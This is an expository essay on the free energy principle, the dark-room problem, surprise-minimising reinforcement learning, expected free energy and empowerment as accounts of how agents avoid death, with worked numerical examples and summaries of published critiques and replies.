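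Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, define surprise as how unlikely a state is given the kind of thing the system is. A fish out of water is in a state uncharacteristic of fish, and if it stays there it will stop being a fish. Friston, Da Costa and Parr explain that in a simulation, the model's prior probabilities determine the steady state, so the modeller can choose to give death a low probability.

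All these choices except the infinite limit make death improbable before anyone calculates surprise, so the principle is closer to the survival reward than it first appears. Physiologists can measure the temperatures at which a species survives, so a defender can answer that biology supplies the distribution. But those measurements already show which states are fatal, and surprise only expresses the result on a different scale.

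### Counterexamples to the free energy lemma

The best-known technical criticisms concern a different part of the argument. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) checks each step of a derivation Friston published in 2013. Its counterexamples are linear systems with Gaussian noise, which can be solved exactly. These systems have no absorbing state, so the derivation has problems even for systems that never die.

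Biehl and colleagues found two different definitions of a Markov blanket in Friston's papers. One requires that internal and external states don't act on each other directly, and the other requires that they be independent at steady state once the blanket states are known. A system can satisfy either definition without the other. For example, internal and external states that don't act on each other directly can still influence each other through the loop of sensing and acting, which can leave them correlated even when the blanket's present state is known.

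They also gave counterexamples to the lemma itself. Even when both definitions hold, there may be no way to assign beliefs to internal states so that the internal and active states move down the gradient of free energy. Where such an assignment exists, the beliefs may still be wrong. In his proof, Friston inferred that the gap between free energy and surprise was zero because its gradient was zero, but a quantity with zero gradient can have any value. Biehl and colleagues built an example in which the gap can be arbitrarily large.

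Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied that some of these observations were correct but that none "confound the FEP". They accepted that early papers had not stated that the principle applies only where both definitions of a blanket hold. They also argued that the size of the gap doesn't matter, because only the slope of free energy affects the motion and a constant gap doesn't change that slope. But they conceded that the gap isn't guaranteed to be constant. They restated the principle as the claim that an observer can always read self-organising systems as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", not that these systems minimise free energy.

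The reply also makes the beliefs depend on the average internal state for a given blanket state, rather than on the organism's internal state at that moment, as in the 2013 version. The organism therefore performs inference only on average. Friston, Da Costa and Parr compare this to the way neuroscientists average a brain's responses to many presentations of the same stimulus.

In a revised version of their critique, dated March 2021, Biehl and colleagues call this a different proposal, to which their counterexamples don't apply. They do question whether it locates the beliefs inside the organism, because the average internal state is a function of the blanket states and so can't contain any information about the world that the blanket lacks. They don't conclude that the general idea is worthless, and their objections don't affect models that assume from the start that an agent minimises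 free energy. But the lemma is false as Friston first stated it, and the claim in the reply is weaker.

### Average motion and actual motion

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined that weaker claim in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* They chose linear systems whose parts influence each other only weakly, reasoning that a principle that fails there is unlikely to hold in anything as complicated as an organism.

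The derivation requires no solenoidal flow between the four parts of the system. Aguilera and colleagues found that this holds only for a very narrow range of systems, in which neighbouring parts influence each other equally in both directions and the parts form a chain from external to sensory to active to internal states. Real senses are rarely like this. For example, a lamp affects the retina much more than the retina affects the lamp. Biehl and colleagues had found the same chain and doubted whether "sensory" was the right word for states that don't directly affect internal states.

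Friston, Da Costa and Parr use a looser condition, which allows solenoidal flow between sensory and external states and between active and internal states. Aguilera and colleagues found similar problems with this version and say it isn't clear how it connects to free-energy minimisation.

Their more serious objection is about averages. Suppose two creatures receive the same sensory input, but because of what each did earlier, one is walking towards food and the other is walking away from it at the same speed. Their average velocity is zero, although neither is standing still. The free-energy derivation takes this kind of average over all the histories that could have led to the present blanket state, then treats the result as a description of how the system's most likely state changes over time.

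Aguilera and colleagues calculated the average flow of the external states and the change in their most likely value for weakly coupled linear systems. Under the symmetry that the derivation needs, the average flow was zero, but the most likely value kept changing. The two agreed only in a world without noise, for an agent that observes its surroundings without affecting them. In one simulation, with couplings of strength 0.1, the path calculated from free energy drifted at random while the real variable did not. The two still diverged when the noise was reduced to a thousandth.

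Aguilera and colleagues argue that saying the principle holds only on average doesn't solve this. A population of animals might maximise its fitness on average, but we could infer little from that about what any one animal will do next. They also found it difficult to tell which of the two claims a given paper was making. The tutorial *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) likewise reports that dense presentations of the theory have often caused confusion.

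Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, replied that the derivations at issue were largely correct but not fatal. He agreed that a version based on probabilities of states is unsuitable for certain simple systems and conjectured that a version based on paths would restore the principle's explanatory power. Friston and his collaborators published such a version in 2023. The surprise of a path is, in the notation of Friston's monograph,

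$$-\ln p(\text{path}) = \frac{1}{4\Gamma}\int \big(\dot{x}-f(x)\big)^2\,dt + \text{a term that depends on how } f \text{ varies along the path}.$$

A path is therefore surprising mainly to the extent that its rate of change, *ẋ*, differs from the flow expected at each point. We can calculate this surprise over any length of time, even if the system never reaches a steady state. In a June 2025 revision, Ramstead and colleagues present the state-based version as the long-time limit of the path-based one.

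Using paths removes the need for an infinite lifetime, but it also weakens the connection between surprise and death. A creature too far from food to reach it in time will starve on every available path, so starving is not surprising. More generally, if a system's usual motion leads to its death, the path to death is the least surprising one. The path-based version can describe a dying animal as well as a recovering one, and it includes no preference between them.

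### A testable claim or a way of describing things

Friston doesn't present the principle itself as falsifiable. In a 2018 interview, he compared it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics, which nobody tries to falsify, and contrasted it with hypotheses about how the brain works. Friston, Da Costa and Parr call the derivation, taken alone, "just a theoretical exercise". Ramstead and colleagues, including Friston, write that the associated mechanics formalises the truism that on average systems do what they do on average.

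*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and says that it can't be falsified as mathematics, but might be when applied to a specific class of real things, which may not satisfy its assumptions. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) repeats this position. Both compare the principle to stationary action, which a physicist can use to simulate a ball's flight but not to learn how to throw the ball. Aguilera and colleagues tested the free energy principle in this limited sense by examining which systems meet its assumptions, and found that very few of the linear systems they studied do.

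The free-energy principle is also difficult to use as a theory of survival because it seems to apply to a pebble as well as to a mouse. Van Es and Kirchhoff discuss this "pebble challenge", which arises because a pebble has an inside, an outside and a surface, and lasts much longer than a mouse. Friston and Klaas Stephan had answered in 2007 that a plant continually exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, whereas a stone is largely at equilibrium. Van Es and Kirchhoff think this distinction needs more work. They propose adding the idea of autonomy, meaning that a living system consists of processes that depend on one another and would stop without continued activity. Autonomy separates mice from pebbles, but it is not part of the original argument.

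Whether the principle predicts anything about an animal depends on where the distribution comes from. If a researcher infers it from the animal's behaviour, the animal will appear to avoid surprise whatever it does. If a moth keeps flying into lamps, for example, the inferred distribution will make lamps probable. But if the researcher fixes the distribution beforehand, say from the body temperatures at which moths of that species survive, the claim that moths act to stay within that range could be false, and a moth flying into a flame would be evidence against it. Ashby's theory of essential variables makes the same prediction without using free energy. Evidence for free energy in particular would have to come from predictions about how an animal's beliefs and actions change together, which require a specific model of what the animal expects to sense.

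## The dark room and planning by expected free energy

An agent that only avoids surprise should, it seems, find a dark, silent room and stay there. Nothing there changes, so the agent can predict everything it senses. But animals play and explore, and most people would find a few days in such a room unbearable. Critics of the free-energy principle call this the dark-room problem.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Christopher Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). Thornton raised a dilemma about where an agent's probabilities come from. Someone who goes to a football match and finds the players running around the edge of the pitch is surprised, but the surprise disappears if they decide they are watching athletics. If an agent can interpret the world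 in any way, then any behaviour reduces surprise under some interpretation, and the theory is true by definition. If the agent has no interpretation and relies on the raw frequencies of its sensations, the theory predicts that it will go to the dark room, which is false.

Friston replied that the objection confuses two quantities. The entropy of the sensations, *H*(*s*), is low in a dark room for any creature. The free-energy principle concerns *H*(*s* | *m*), the average surprise of those sensations under the creature's own model *m*. Suppose a creature's model gives darkness a probability of 0.05 at any moment. In the dark room its sensations never vary, so their entropy is zero, but each one carries 3.0 nats of surprise. For a cave animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.99, each carries 0.01 nats. Friston pointed out that cave animals do exist and stay in the dark because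 they evolved to live there. He admitted that this was circular, since it says that dark-room agents can exist only if they can exist, but thought it no more circular than the idea that the fittest survive.

Thornton answered with four imaginary robots that film football matches. "Reduce surprise" describes all four equally well, but they assign probabilities differently, so they respond differently to a patch of pink pixels in the corner of the image. One robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the edge of the patch. Another treats the patch as normal and does nothing. A third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, because its model assigns high probability to texture everywhere. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

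Clark thought that selection would narrow the choice, because only robots whose probabilities suited their job would last. Friston went further and claimed that each environment has a single optimal inhabitant, the one with the lowest average free energy. When Clark objected that many species share a woodland, Friston said that one could in principle rank them by their average surprise. Such a ranking may not mean much, since a barnacle's sensations are presumably less varied than a crab's, but that doesn't make it better at surviving or leaving descendants.

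### Hunger is predictable too

Sun and Firestone's *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) applied the objection to predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's basic aim is to minimise errors in its predictions. Hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, because it gets steadily worse until the person dies. If prediction error is all that matters, someone who correctly predicts their own starvation has no reason to prevent it. So it is not enough to give the obvious reply that anyone in a dark room will eventually get hungry and leave.

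Friston had suggested that people also make predictions about themselves, including that they don't linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone agreed that this would get the agent out of the room, but compared it to an answer given by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When the linguist Noam Chomsky asked why people talk to themselves when nobody rewards them, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that such an explanation fits anything a person might do. Similarly, a theorist can explain dancing by a prediction that one won't stand still, and giving to charity by a prediction that one will do good deeds.

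They also asked why a prediction should lead to action. A thirsty person who predicts that they will drink can remove the error by drinking or by dropping the prediction, which is often easier. People who are fasting, on hunger strike or near unsafe water seem to change theirs, which counts against the idea that such predictions are fixed. Adding an exception to the theory for each case would only list what people do, without explaining it.

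Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, replied that agents need some predictions that are too optimistic. During a famine, the body still expects an adequate glucose level, and the resulting error drives the search for food. The agent's confidence in an expectation, called its precision, helps determine whether an error changes the expectation or the behaviour. In a hunger striker, social or political expectations temporarily have more precision than bodily ones. Van de Cruys and colleagues also claimed that the theory is testable, because once a researcher has specified the organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else the organism does must follow from minimising prediction error in the long run.

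*Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, a rejoinder by Sun and Firestone, adds an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room. This "Homeostatic Room" satisfies every bodily expectation, yet few people would want to stay in it. Optimistic predictions could also include seeing friends and going on hikes, but then what counts as optimistic depends on what the person wants. An ascetic would find the prospect of a day of solitary meditation optimistic, while somebody else would find it gloomy. Sun and Firestone conclude that the theory reintroduces desires under another name.

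Their most awkward cases for the theory are pessimistic predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may bring less cash or ask friends to keep watch. If predictions caused the behaviour they describe, this one would make the person drink more, and the friends, who now expect it too, would encourage it. Van de Cruys and colleagues can partly answer this by appealing to precision, since perhaps only some expectations drive action. But the theory then needs a way to identify those expectations other than by observing which ones people act on.

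In an unpublished letter, *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) raised a different problem, that a brain that passes on only its errors may be slow to respond to danger, which often leaves little time. Suppose someone finds an elephant inside their front door. If the error signal indicates only that the brain's guess was wrong, the brain has to keep guessing. If the signal describes every difference between the guess and the elephant, it contains enough information to describe the elephant directly. Klein accepts that error signals work well in particular systems, such as those that control movement, but doesn't think this makes them a plausible basis for all motivation.

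### What the reply puts into the expectations

The most common reply is that a creature built to expect food and warmth is surprised by hunger. This can be tested on a creature that has spent a day in the dark without eating. If it has learned from experience, it gives hunger a probability of perhaps 0.99, so being hungry carries only 0.01 nats of surprise. If it has a fixed expectation of being hungry 5% of the time, the surprise is 3.0 nats, however long it stays there. Only the fixed expectation gives the creature a reason to leave, but that expectation is wrong as a forecast.

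The creature's expectation of being fed must also change little in response to evidence. Suppose it starts with the equivalent of a hundred past observations, 95 fed and 5 hungry, and adds each new observation to these counts. After another hundred observations, all hungry, it expects hunger 52.5% of the time, and the surprise of being hungry has fallen to 0.64 nats. A creature that learned this way would care less about food as a famine went on.

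The prior expectations therefore have to specify which bodily states are good, how bad each departure from them is, which expectations the creature may revise, and which need takes priority when two conflict. For example, if the creature expects to be hungry 5% of the time and dangerously cold 0.1% of the time, cold is worse by 3.9 nats, so it may stay hungry to keep warm. A reward function would contain much of the same information. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* says that natural selection supplies some of it, such as an aversion to low blood sugar or dehydration. That is plausible, and it answers the dark-room objection for bodily needs. But any theory of motivation, including one that uses rewards, can use evolution to explain a preference for food.

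The creature still needs accurate forecasts. If it believed that it would soon be fed no matter what it did, it would have no reason to get up. So it needs one set of probabilities for what will happen if it stays in the room and another for what it is trying to bring about.

### An agent that expects more of its own past

Berseth, Geng and colleagues introduced SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning) in 2019 as an attempt to do without built-in expectations about food or safety. At each step, the agent fits a simple probability distribution to the states it has visited in the current episode. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability that this distribution assigns to the next state, so it earns more for reaching states like those in its past. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then looks for the policy that collects the most reward. The policy also receives the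 distribution's current parameters as an input, because the same state can earn different rewards after different histories.

A SMiRL agent looks for a dark room, but in a disruptive world, finding one and staying there takes skill. Suppose an agent stands in a street where ten things are equally likely to happen at each step. Once it has learned these frequencies, its reward is ln 0.1, or about −2.3, per step. If it can go indoors and shut the door, its view stops changing and its reward climbs towards zero, so it learns to use the door. If the street is always empty, standing outside is just as good and the agent has nothing to learn.

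Berseth and colleagues chose environments that repeatedly disturb the agent. In the video game Tetris, new pieces keep falling, and the board stays familiar only if the agent clears rows. The agent learned to do this without any reward for points. Other SMiRL agents learned to avoid enemies in the shooting game Doom, and a simulated humanoid learned to avoid falling.

Survival in these tasks depends on living being more predictable than dying, which isn't true everywhere. Suppose a creature lives for twenty steps, spread evenly over ten states, and then enters a dead state that never changes. After twenty dead steps, it has been dead for half its history, and the reward for the next dead step is −0.7, compared with −2.3 for a typical living step. After 180 dead steps, the reward is −0.1. If the modeller instead ends the episode at death, the reward for every later step is zero. No living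 step can do better, because the reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive. In either case, a long enough episode can make death attractive, much as a reward of −1 per living step does.

Later work changed what the agent is surprised by, or when it avoids surprise. In *Information Is Power* (2021), Rhinehart and colleagues gave the agent only a partial view of its world and rewarded it for having predictable beliefs about the whole. Looking away from a moving object doesn't help this agent, because it still doesn't know where the object is. Their agents learned to find moving objects and bring them under control. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Hugessen and colleagues let an agent choose between seeking and avoiding surprise, depending on which gives it more influence over how unpredictable its world is. This helps in calm worlds, where a SMiRL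 agent would do nothing, but it abandons the idea that avoiding surprise is enough.

### How to score a plan

Active inference, the theory of behaviour built on the free-energy principle, keeps the forecast and the aim separate when an agent plans. It scores each possible plan π, a sequence of actions, by its expected free energy. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, whose author is the philosopher Alex Kiefer, sets out the calculation for observations *o* and hidden states *s*:

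1. The agent predicts the states its plan will lead to, *Q*(*s* | π), and from these the observations it will make, *Q*(*o* | π).
2. It has a preference distribution *P*(*o*), the probabilities it assigns in advance to the observations it seeks.
3. The risk of the plan is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones.
4. Its ambiguity is the entropy that the observations would still have if the agent knew the hidden state, averaged over the states the plan is likely to reach.
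5. Expected free energy, written *G*, is risk plus ambiguity, added up over the steps of the plan:

$$G_\pi = \sum_t \Big[ D\big(Q(o_t\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(o_t)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s_t\mid\pi)}\big[H(P(o_t\mid s_t))\big] \Big].$$

The agent gives each plan a probability proportional to e^(−*G*), so plans with lower *G* are more likely. The probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of the plans that begin with it.

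Suppose there is food either to the left or to the right of a dark room, and the creature thinks both equally likely. It can stay in the dark, look at a signpost that always points to the food, or look at a weathervane that points left or right at random. It can therefore observe darkness, an arrow pointing left or an arrow pointing right. Suppose it prefers the three observations equally, so each has a preference of one third.

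| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 25% |
| Look at the signpost | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 50% |
| Look at the weathervane | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 25% |

The signpost and the weathervane have the same risk, because the creature expects each to point left or right with equal probability. But the ambiguity term penalizes the weathervane, because its direction would be just as unpredictable if the creature already knew where the food was. An agent that only sought varied sensations would value both equally.

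Expected free energy also equals the average surprise of the predicted observations under the preference distribution, minus the information the agent expects to gain about hidden states. In the example, the average surprise is 1.10 nats for every plan, and the plan to visit the signpost is better only because it provides ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about the food.

### How far curiosity gets the agent out of the room

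Seth, Millidge and colleagues used this second form in *Curious Inferences* to answer Sun and Firestone. An agent that minimises free energy over a long period has to reduce its uncertainty about the world, even if its prediction errors rise for a while, so it leaves the dark room to learn. Seth and colleagues add that this yields testable predictions about behaviour such as eye movements.

The argument works for the creature above unless it strongly prefers the dark. If its preference for darkness is *d* and the two arrows share the rest equally, staying scores −ln *d* and reading the signpost scores −ln(1 − *d*), so the creature is more likely to stay only if *d* is greater than 0.5. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* also says that expected free energy solves the dark-room problem, but its reason is that humans, unlike bats, don't expect to spend long periods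 in the dark. This reason is about preferences and would apply even if there were nothing outside to learn.

If the food never moves, the creature learns nothing from reading the signpost a second time, so the signpost then scores 1.10, the same as the dark room. A changing world would keep the creature curious. But much of what people do teaches them very little. Sun and Firestone mention listening to a favourite song again, or a dying patient taking a long-planned trip. They also complain that Seth and colleagues don't say how far ahead agents look, which could be a day or a lifetime. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail.

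It is also doubtful whether curiosity follows from the free-energy principle itself. Correct updating lowers free energy until it equals surprise. So if the creature used its preferences as the model and scored plans by the free energy it would have *after* updating, all three plans would score 1.10 and the signpost would have no advantage. Expected free energy rewards information because it uses the creature's beliefs from *before* the observation. The preprint of *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* makes a similar point about where the information term comes from. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, who all worked on the reply to Sun and Firestone, concluded in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) that exploration doesn't follow directly from minimising free energy in the future. A modeller can still choose expected free energy because it produces sensible exploration,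 but that choice is an additional assumption.

### When expected free energy is a survival reward

In a fully observed world, the agent always knows which state it is in, so ambiguity is zero and the preference distribution *q*(*s*) can apply directly to states. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove two results about this case in the supplement to their work on maximum occupancy. Their agent chooses each action based on its current state, whereas the plans above fixed all the actions in advance.

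The first result is that the best policy is deterministic except for ties. Over a finite number of steps, the expected free energy from state *s* at time *t* is

$$G_t(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[D\big(p(s'\mid s,a)\,\|\,q(s')\big) + \sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,G_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

The expression in the large brackets is the score of a single action, and the policy's score is a weighted average of these. Nothing comes after the final step, so each action's score there is its risk. If two actions score 1.0 and 1.2, any mixture scores more than 1.0, so the agent does best to always choose the action that scores 1.0. The agent can mix actions without raising the average only if they tie for the lowest score. The same reasoning then applies to the step before, and so on back to the present.

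The second result concerns an endless future with discounting, in which each action leads to a single known state. All the probability then falls on one *s*′, so the divergence is just −ln *q*(*s*′) and

$$G(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\big[-\ln q(s') + \gamma\,G(s')\big].$$

Minimising this is the same as maximising a discounted reward of ln *q*(*s*′) per step. Suppose the agent prefers a hundred living states equally, giving each a probability of almost 0.01, and gives death a probability of one in a million. Each living step then earns about −4.6 and each dead step about −13.8. As with rewards of 1 and 0, only the order of the two numbers affects the agent's choices, so it behaves exactly like an agent rewarded for survival.

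The preference for death has to be greater than zero. Otherwise every dead step would be infinitely bad, and a creature certain to starve would have no reason to prefer ten more steps of life to four.

This agent has no reason to avoid the dark room if the room contains food. It can already see everything, so exploring gives it no new information, and it values all living states equally. Sun and Firestone's Homeostatic Room is therefore as good to it as any other place where it could survive as long. If it values one state even slightly more than the others, and can stay in that state forever, it will eventually settle there.

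The equivalence fails if actions have random results. Suppose two living states have a preference of almost 0.5 each, death has one in a million, and the plan has one step left. One action always leads to the same living state and scores 0.69. Another is equally likely to lead to either living state but kills the agent 5% of the time, and it scores 0.49. The agent takes the second action because its score is lower, as its outcomes are closer to the even spread the agent prefers. A survival-reward agent would never do this. In longer plans, each further step spent dead adds 13.8 nats, so the agent accepts less risk of death.

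### Does active inference choose a single plan?

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use the determinism result to argue that active inference can't explain why animals vary their behaviour. Kiefer replies that a full treatment also maximises the entropy of the distribution over plans. The agent is uncertain about which plan it will follow, just as it is uncertain about hidden states, and variational inference normally keeps such beliefs as spread out as the evidence allows. The quantity to minimise is then the generalised free energy,

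$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q(\pi)}[G_\pi] - H(Q(\pi)),$$

where *Q*(π) is the probability of each plan. The entropy term makes it costly to put all the probability on one plan. With scores of 1.0 and 1.2, the best distribution gives the better plan 55% and the other 45%.

Each claim is correct about the quantity it concerns. The proof covers an agent that minimises expected free energy alone, and Kiefer's preprint concedes that this quantity is not enough to produce varied plans. The entropy term also matters less when differences between plans accumulate over time. If one plan is worse by 0.2 nats at every step for fifty steps, the difference totals 10 nats, and the agent prefers the better plan by about 22,000 to 1.

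Kiefer also objects that the experiments behind the comparison let the agent see the whole state of its world, so the ambiguity term has no effect. The equivalence with a survival reward has the same limitation. An animal that can't see whether there is food behind a rock may have a reason to look that a survival reward doesn't directly give it, although an agent rewarded for survival would also look if the information could help it live longer.

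The entropy term has its largest effect when many plans are equally safe. Suppose that nine plans that keep the agent alive begin with one action, only one begins with another, and all ten score the same. The agent then takes the first action 90% of the time, so it tends to keep its options open even though having options isn't among its preferences. This result depends on which plans the modeller allows. If the modeller split the tenth plan into nine equally good versions, the agent would take each action half the time.

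## Empowerment and the loss of all influence at death

An active-inference agent keeps its options open at most as a side effect of how it weighs its plans. Empowerment makes having options the objective and counts only those that lead to different results. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed it as a guide for agents that don't yet know what they will need to do. Their examples include money, high status in a group of chimpanzees and a large number of legal moves in Othello, all of which let an agent do more later. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, add the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open.

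A dead agent can't do anything that makes a difference, so its empowerment is zero, the lowest possible value. Death is therefore bad by this measure, even though no designer has given it a low reward or a low probability.

### Variety and control

Let *A* be a sequence of *n* actions and *S*′ the state, or the agent's observation, at the end of it. The mutual information between them is the average amount that one tells an observer about the other:

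$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S'\mid A).$$

*H*(*S*′) is the variety of the outcomes. *H*(*S*′ | *A*) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when the actions are known, so it is small if the agent has good control. The empowerment of a state *s* is the largest value this difference can take over all the ways of choosing the actions:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S').$$

Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity and use it to measure how much information a noisy line can carry. In empowerment, the same agent sends the message by acting and receives it by sensing.

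If every action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, because the agent gets the most variety by making those states equally likely. A creature on an open grid that can stay put or step in four directions can reach five cells, which gives 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach three, which gives 1.58 bits. If it is dead it can reach only one state, so its empowerment is 0. Extra actions that lead to the same cells do not increase empowerment.

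Empowerment is also zero when outcomes vary but the creature's actions don't influence them. Suppose each of four actions sends the creature to one of four cells at random. The outcomes have 2 bits of variety, but all 2 bits of uncertainty remain after the action is known, so empowerment is 0. If the creature instead has two actions, left and right, and slips the opposite way 10% of the time, the outcomes have 1 bit of variety and 0.47 bits of remaining uncertainty, so empowerment is 0.53 bits.

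An agent's empowerment also depends on what it knows. Suppose a door has one lever that opens it and one that shuts it, and somebody swaps them at random every night. An agent that knows today's arrangement has 1 bit of empowerment, and one that doesn't has none. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, tried something similar with a robot dog that tilted its head and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. They sometimes put a book there, and they searched for the one-bit memory that most increased the robot's empowerment. When the book made a significant difference, the search tended to find a memory that helped almost as much as knowing whether the book was there.

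The action probabilities that achieve the maximum are used only to score the state. In most of these models, the agent then moves towards states with high scores. It may do very little there, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that empowerment agents tend to end up with deterministic policies.

### Why long horizons are expensive

When outcomes are uncertain, researchers usually find the maximum with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. It then measures how much each sequence's outcomes differ from the average outcome, raises the probability of the more distinctive sequences, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

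Suppose one action always leads left, another always leads right, and a third leads to either side with equal probability. If all three actions are equally likely, the mutual information is 0.67 bits. The first update lowers the third action's probability from 33% to 20%, which raises the information to 0.80 bits. Two more updates raise it to 0.94 bits, and it approaches 1 bit as the probability of the useless third action approaches zero.

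The algorithm has to evaluate every sequence of actions. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten. In continuous worlds, it also has to estimate the outcomes of each sequence by sampling. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes this as too slow for a robot that has to act in real time. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) lists several faster methods, including one by Mohamed and Rezende that doesn't need a model of the world.

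*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses another shortcut. It treats the effect of small changes in the actions as linear and adds Gaussian noise to the sensor. Water-filling, a standard method, then gives the capacity directly by putting most of the agent's limited effort into the directions in which its actions have the largest effect. This avoids listing the sequences, but the result is approximate if the effects aren't linear.

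### Deaths beyond the horizon

An agent with a short horizon can't take account of a death beyond that horizon. In the earlier corridor with food at one end, a creature burns one unit of energy per step. Suppose two creatures stand five steps from the food, one with five units left and the other with four. The first can just reach the food, but the second will die whatever it does. The table gives their empowerment in bits.

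| Horizon | Five units left | Four units left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 3 steps | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 4 steps | 2.58 | 0 |
| 5 steps | 1 | 0 |

The doomed creature and the one that can save itself have equal empowerment at a horizon of three steps, and their empowerment differs only at horizons of four steps or more. At five steps, the creature that can save itself can end up either at the food or dead, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

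In these calculations, every death is the same state. If the model had a separate death state for each location, the doomed creature's four-step empowerment would be 2.58 bits, because it could still choose where to die. A modeller can avoid this by defining empowerment over what the agent senses and assuming that a dead agent senses nothing.

A very long horizon doesn't work either. An animal that will be dead in a thousand years has zero empowerment over that horizon in every state, so the measure gives it no basis for choosing between actions. The horizon has to be long enough to include the dangers an animal can avoid but short enough to exclude its inevitable death. Klyubin and colleagues call the horizon the main free variable of their model. In their example, chasing prey uses a predator's energy and so lowers its empowerment in the short term, but raises it over a longer period if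 it catches the prey.

Empowerment also counts death as one of the states the agent can reach. On an open grid, an agent can reach 13 cells in two steps. Next to a long wall it can reach nine, which gives it an empowerment of 3.17 bits. Next to a cliff it can reach the same nine cells or die, and this tenth outcome raises its empowerment to 3.32 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore prefers being next to a cliff to being next to a wall. It has no reason to jump, since its empowerment would then be zero, but it may accept some risk of falling.

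Suppose the creature can choose between a safe spot with four reachable cells and an exposed one with five, where it has a 5% chance of dying at each step whatever it does. One-step empowerment is 2 bits at the safe spot and 95% of 2.32 bits, or 2.21 bits, at the exposed one, so the creature chooses the exposed spot. A survival-reward agent would choose the safe one. A longer horizon helps because the risk accumulates. The chance of surviving twenty steps at the exposed spot is only 36%, which reduces the creature's twenty-step empowerment there to 36% of what it would be without the risk.

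### Boxes, mazes and a predator in a footnote

The first experiments, by Klyubin and colleagues in 2005, did not include death. An agent on an endless grid could reach 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells in *n* steps, so its five-step empowerment was log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, everywhere. They then added a box. If the box couldn't move, it blocked some paths, and empowerment near it fell to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent could push the box and perceive its position, empowerment near it rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could control both its own position and the box's. If the agent could push the box but not perceive it, the box did not change its empowerment.

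They also calculated empowerment in a ten-by-ten maze. One-step empowerment ranged from 1 bit in a dead end to 2.32 bits in an open cell. Over ten steps, the cells with the highest empowerment tended to be those with the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze. An agent could therefore find a central position from local calculations, without a map of the whole maze.

Klyubin and colleagues mention survival only in a footnote. They suggest that if a predator roamed the maze, one could assume that all actions have the same effect once it has eaten the agent, so empowerment would drop to zero. This assumption is reasonable, but the modeller has to make it, just as the modeller has to assume a single dead state in the corridor.

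### Why empowered agents balance poles

In their 2008 work, Klyubin and colleagues studied a standard problem in control theory, a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons for 0.06 seconds at a time. They calculated the agent's empowerment over ten pushes, which allowed 1,024 possible sequences. The agent's sensor reported only the final angle of the pole, with the range from lying on one side to lying on the other divided into 101 steps.

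When the pole and cart started at rest, empowerment was highest with the pole upright. Beyond a critical angle it dropped abruptly to zero, because the pole would fall the same way whatever the agent did. Klyubin and colleagues then let a controller choose, at each step, the push that led to the state with the highest ten-step empowerment. The controller balanced the pole without being given that task or a reward for it.

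An upright pole is empowering because it is unstable. Near the top, gravity amplifies a small push, whereas near the bottom it pulls the pole back. For small angles, a brief push moves an upright pendulum in proportion to sinh(ω*t*) and a hanging one in proportion to sin(ω*t*), where *t* is the time since the push and ω depends on the pendulum's length. If both pendulums are one metre long, the same push moves the upright one four times as far in 0.64 seconds. With the same small sensor error in both cases, the agent can tell apart about four times as many outcomes, which adds 2 bits of empowerment. The advantage is smaller if random gusts also push the pendulum, since gravity amplifies those too.

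In the simulation, a pole that leaned to one side while swinging back towards the vertical had up to 0.07 bits more empowerment than one standing upright. The experimenters could start the system in such a state, but the agent couldn't reach one by its own actions, so the controller balanced the pole upright instead.

The controller's avoidance of a fallen pole also depended on what it could sense. A fallen pole resembled death in this experiment because the only thing the agent could sense had stopped responding. The cart can still roll after the pole has fallen, so an agent that also sensed the cart's position would still have some empowerment.

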